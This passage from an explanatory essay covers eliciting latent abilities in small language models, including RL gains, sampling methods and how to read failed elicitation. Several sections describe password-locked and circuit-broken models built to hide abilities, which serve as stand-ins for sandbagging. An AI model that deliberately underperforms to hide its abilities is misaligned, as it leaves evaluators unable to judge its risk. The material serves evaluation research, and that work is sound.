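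A second experiment shows that the model may need very little from pretraining. The model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but in another kind it saw only the simplest problems, with two operations. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skill in that kind of story to 20 operations when these two-operation problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. The team also found that some mid-training on problems at the edge of what the model could solve, followed by reinforcement learning, did better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone with the same computation.

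These results show that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary small models, which learn from much messier data that may already cover most kinds of school mathematics.

### Combining known skills

A model may fail a long problem only because it is unreliable at steps it already knows, as in the earlier five-step example. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a "multiplicative barrier", because the chance of a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the solution.

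Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It solves a 12-step problem in 0.2% of attempts, so 128 attempts have a 24% chance of including a success that training can reward. For a 20-step problem, that chance is 0.5%. If training on the shorter problems raises accuracy to 90% per step, the model will solve the 20-step problem in 12% of single attempts.

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required two of those skills together. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots, and it stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

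Training on combined problems seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to one became an input to the next, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But a model that scores 40% can already solve many of these chains, so most of the gain could be greater reliability.

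The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations. They mastered calculations that split into two balanced parts earlier than long, lopsided ones, and remained weak on some lopsided arrangements of the same depth. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to combine its skills in new ways, but a model that learns one combination may still fail on another.

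### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes the answers a model already favors more likely, better sampling from the starting model might produce the same gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. An answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with 40% probability, and another leads to two answers with 30% probability each. Sharpening the choice of opening by the same power selects the second opening 84% of the time, because its answers total 60%. Sharpening complete answers selects the first opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the most likely answer.

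A computer cannot list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result step by step.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the sharpened probabilities of the two versions, allowing for how likely the model was to propose each. It keeps the new one if it compares well, and sometimes even if it doesn't.
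4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

This generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to get similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
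| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

The method uses no answer key, reward or other model, so any ability it brings out must already be in the starting model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it produced 87% of the gain from GRPO, although lowering the sampling temperature alone produced 67% of that gain. Unlike GRPO, it solved as many problems as the starting model when many answers were sampled per problem (large k). The programming result is less informative about reinforcement learning because the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. Memorisation is also a concern for Qwen on MATH-500, because a method that favours likely text would also favour remembered solutions.

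In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They used Karan and Du's method on three base models, with a baseline that already sampled at temperature 0.6. On MATH-500, the method closed only 18% to 27% of the gap between the base models and the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, rose from 46.2% to 49.7%, while its trained version scored 59.3%. On AIME, the method gave no consistent gain.

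The starting model could still solve most of the AIME problems. With 256 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of them, and its trained version solved 61.4%. The sampling method also had trouble with long answers and nearly doubled the share that ended without a result, which suggests that the most likely text is not always the best reasoning.

To find out what the trained model did differently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter base model write AIME answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%.

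The base model had expert guidance throughout, as in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiment, so we can't tell from this result what it could do alone. The result does suggest that the useful changes are choices at a few points in each solution. The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model did. Training had therefore taught useful choices that were not reflected in the trained model's own pass@256, perhaps because its attempts had also become less varied.

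### What a crossing shows at a given k

Once the pass@k curves cross, the starting model solves more problems within k attempts than the trained model does. Training may still have added some problems, because the model can learn to solve new ones while losing a larger number of others. To find the new ones, researchers have to compare the models problem by problem and retest the starting model on those it failed. They should also use a generous token limit and check the reasoning.

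If the curves do not cross, the trained model may have learned to solve new problems, or k may be too small to show a crossing. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) and Yang both derive limits on how often the curves can cross, but those limits depend on success rates that a test may not be able to measure. Yang's method used results from 256 attempts to predict the outcome at 4,096, and it wrongly predicted that the SFT model would fall behind.

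If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, but it may not be zero. Training can find much rarer solutions, since a cheap run may involve more than a million attempts. A problem that seems newly solvable in a test with k = 1,024 could therefore be one that the starting model could already solve on rare attempts.

For small models on competition mathematics, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning improves scores mainly by eliciting ability the starting model already has. In Yang's tests, pass@1 rose by 8 points for DeepScaleR, 11 for ProRL and 23 for one of the GRPO versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but their starting models caught up within about 200 attempts per problem. Three other public models with 1.5 billion parameters were still ahead of their starting models after 128 attempts. However, two of the three came from a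 base model that hit the length limit in 78% of its attempts, so that base model may be able to solve more than its scores suggest. The starting models for DeepScaleR and ProRL had already been through expensive training on R1's solutions, so their results don't show whether the original base model could have solved the same problems.

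## What does a failed attempt at elicitation show?

A failed attempt at elicitation is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a model scores 60% after an intervention, and luck and memorised answers don't explain the score, then 60% is a lower bound on what the model can do after that intervention. A score that stays at 10% doesn't set an upper bound by itself, because the model may lack the ability or the method may be unable to bring it out. Many failed attempts under the same test conditions do set an upper limit on the model's success rate under those conditions. That limit doesn't extend to elicitation as a whole, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the prompts, training sets and rewards that someone might try.

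For example, the 29 R1 traces that did little for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not reveal the limit for models of that size, as VibeThinker-1.5B showed after far more training. (Its success does not show that the ability was latent, either.)

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability there was to find, so researchers have built models with hidden abilities that they can measure. Most of this research is meant to prepare for models that might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", but the same tests are useful when a model underperforms for ordinary reasons.

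### Hiding an ability on purpose

A password-locked model is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

1. Researchers take a capable model and a much weaker one, such as a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.
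2. They fine-tune the capable model to write good answers when it sees the password and to imitate the weak model's answers when it does not.
3. They try to recover the good answers without using the password.
4. They compare the result with the model's score when it gets the password, which shows how much there was to recover.

The default password was an ordinary sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully. Most of the prompts on which the model was trained to answer poorly contained a different, irrelevant sentence, so that it would learn to respond to the password rather than to any extra text.

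Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on competition mathematics, programming, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others.

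Reinforcement learning, which used no demonstrations, was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating Pythia's very poor answers, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. The model could still do the mathematics when given the password, so it had ability that reinforcement learning did not elicit.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

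Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the test harder with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both ordinary and circuit-broken locked models, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

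Later experiments on the same locked models complicate that advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four of these models, all versions of Mistral. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. The last method trains a small adjustment to attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activity changes when a model hides an ability.

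| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
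| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

No method did best on all four models. Someone who tried only full fine-tuning on the two ordinary locked models would have concluded that the models knew almost nothing, although five examples in the prompt raised both above 50%. Fine-tuning results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs on the locked base model. The poor results may be due to too few demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

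Whether steering worked also depended on how researchers did it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's activations with and without the password and took the average difference as a direction. In a locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activations lay at about −28 along this direction without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers moved the activations from −28 towards +68, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, or roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, which is short of that point, recovered only 34% of the lost accuracy on average, while setting it to the unlocked value recovered 98%.

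Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this form of steering recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. But the steering took its target from activations recorded with the password, which an evaluator would not have. In a test that didn't use the password, it recovered only about 28%. The experiment shows that the earlier failure came from the type of steering, but it doesn't give evaluators an equally good substitute for fine-tuning.

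Another method, training a model to stop refusing requests, had unlocked models in earlier studies but improved none of those that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task did unlock both of their locked models, which were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

Their results also show why a gain in score is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden. One locked model gained about 35 points on computer security challenges after training on a single demonstration, but the password raised its score by only 13. Some models that had never been locked gained about 10 points on other tests. The researchers chose the stage of training with the highest test score, which may explain part of these gains, but the training may also have improved the models beyond their original ability.

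### How good is the analogy?

A locked model had the whole ability before researchers hid it, and the locking process kept training that ability on prompts with the password. Elicitation only has to make the model behave as if the password were present. But a small model that has half learned algebra has no complete skill to elicit. If it chooses the right step 30% of the time, training has to make many separate choices more reliable. High recovery rates on locked models may therefore overstate how well elicitation methods work on partly learned skills.

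Some direct evidence suggests that these locks are shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. In the main experiments, even training on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved the locked model on two of the four tasks. The locks can also be imprecise. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes inserting a model's stored internal state for a password into its processing of other prompts. The state for a wrong password restored the ability as fully as the state for the right one.

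Circuit-broken models could be misleading in the opposite direction. Their makers designed them to resist elicitation, whereas ordinary pretraining isn't intended to stop a small model from using its algebra. Low recovery from a circuit-broken model may therefore make a method look less effective than it would be on an ordinary model.

A method that cannot unlock even an ordinary locked model is too weak for its failures on other models to be much evidence that they lack an ability. If it can unlock one, its failure on a similar small model makes it less likely that the small model has a fully developed hidden ability. The failure is much weaker evidence against a half-learned ability that more training could strengthen.

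### When a failure counts

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what an evaluator would have to argue before treating a score after fine-tuning as close to a model's limit. Applied to an ordinary small model, the argument has three parts:

- Whatever holds the model back on the test must also hold it back on the training problems.
- The training must penalise that weakness.
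- The training must be effective enough to remove what it penalises.

An elicitation attempt can fail because of its training tasks, its demonstrations or its reinforcement learning. One of the models in Taylor and colleagues' study was locked only on computer security challenges, and training it on other tasks did not unlock its ability on those challenges. SFT on long traces penalises a small model for departing from the teacher's text, even if a shorter solution would suit it better. Redwood Research likewise warns that models may do worse by copying human strategies than by using ones that fit their own strengths. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt at it fails.

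Failures by several methods are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than one failure is, provided the methods do not share a flaw. Suppose each method misses an existing ability one time in five, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model has it. One failure lowers the probability to 17%, and three independent failures lower it to under 1%. But if a short token limit causes every miss, all three methods will fail together and the probability stays at 17%.

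Elicitation methods that work quite differently can all fail on the same model. Steering, fine-tuning and a specially trained prompt each recovered less than 20% of the lost accuracy on the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built. Yet the models scored within four points of the accuracy expected without a lock when given the password. Someone without the password would have seen all three methods fail and wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

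It therefore helps to try the method on a comparable model that is known to have the ability. The 29-trace experiment lacked such a control. Researchers could add one by locking DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which can reason at length, so that it imitates an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then training it on the same 29 traces. If its reasoning came back, the original failure would be fair evidence that the ordinary model had no comparable ability ready to use. If it did not, 29 traces would be too weak a test at this size.

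Evaluators can also increase their effort and see whether the score levels off. A score that is still rising after 1,000 examples hasn't reached its limit, but one that levels off may show only the limit of one kind of training. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model on reference explanations of coding mistakes, its accuracy stayed well below its level with the password, however many explanations they added. Training it instead on explanations written by the strong model it had learned to imitate raised its accuracy almost to that level. Evaluators therefore have to vary the demonstrations, rewards and training settings as well as the amount of effort.

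### What evaluators do about it

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. Evaluators improve their set-up on one group of tasks, then measure the model on another. They also sort the model's failures by how easy they seem to fix.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if a simple, general fix should remove it. Examples include a badly formatted answer, a repetitive habit or a token limit that stops the model too early. Evaluators should fix such problems even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the practice tasks but not correct any that remain in the final test. A third group covers trade-offs, where a fix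 for one task may harm another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

By this standard, many of the unfinished and badly formatted answers in small-model baselines should not count as missing ability. Sorting these failures takes judgement, because a better prompt can fix looping caused by a poor one, but a model that loops whenever a problem becomes difficult may have a deeper weakness. METR acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make the final estimate too low or too high, and describes its original recommendations as informed guesses that it had not tested in a full evaluation.

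Under the guidelines, evaluators can stop once they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. They should also run the whole procedure on a reference model to check that it gives a reasonable score. METR suggests also testing a password-locked model, since a good procedure should give it the same score as before it was locked. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to do so.

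According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice have a similar duty to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects people to use it. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computation while the model answers. A low score obtained with only a default prompt would not meet this standard.

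Because later methods may still do better, METR recommends adding a safety margin to the measured result. For example, if a score of 50% would require extra safeguards, a 20-point margin would mean applying them to a model that scores 35%. METR's preliminary estimates of such margins came from software agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they give little guidance on mathematics scores in small models. A single margin would also be hard to choose for those scores, because the gain from the same training can vary widely between models. Training on one problem, for instance, doubled the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but barely changed that of its instruction-tuned version.

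The margin matters more when the model's weights are public. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation when better methods appear and restrict access if the results are worrying, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Redwood Research points out that a team of testers can stand in for the people likely to misuse a model under present conditions, but probably not for the whole research community as its methods improve over several years. Cheap elicitation makes this problem worse because, at about $9 per run, thousands of people could try different data and rewards, and the evaluator's estimate would be too low if even one of them succeeded.

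### From small models to large ones

A method's failure in a small model is a poor guide to how it will work in a large one. For instance, developers who tried the 29 traces only on a small Qwen2.5 model to save money would have underestimated the 32-billion-parameter version.

The effect of model size is also too inconsistent for a simple correction. When Le and colleagues set the activations of locked Qwen2.5 models to zero along the password direction, they recovered 97% of the lost accuracy at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 14 billion and 6% at 32 billion. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the same operation recovered all of it. Small models are still useful for finding out how a method can fail, because experiments on them are easy to repeat with many settings and random seeds.

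Evaluators also have fewer good training examples for the largest models, because the strongest models may have no better teacher on some tasks, while a small model can learn from a much stronger one. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on demonstrations from a weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the locked models did better than Llama but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.
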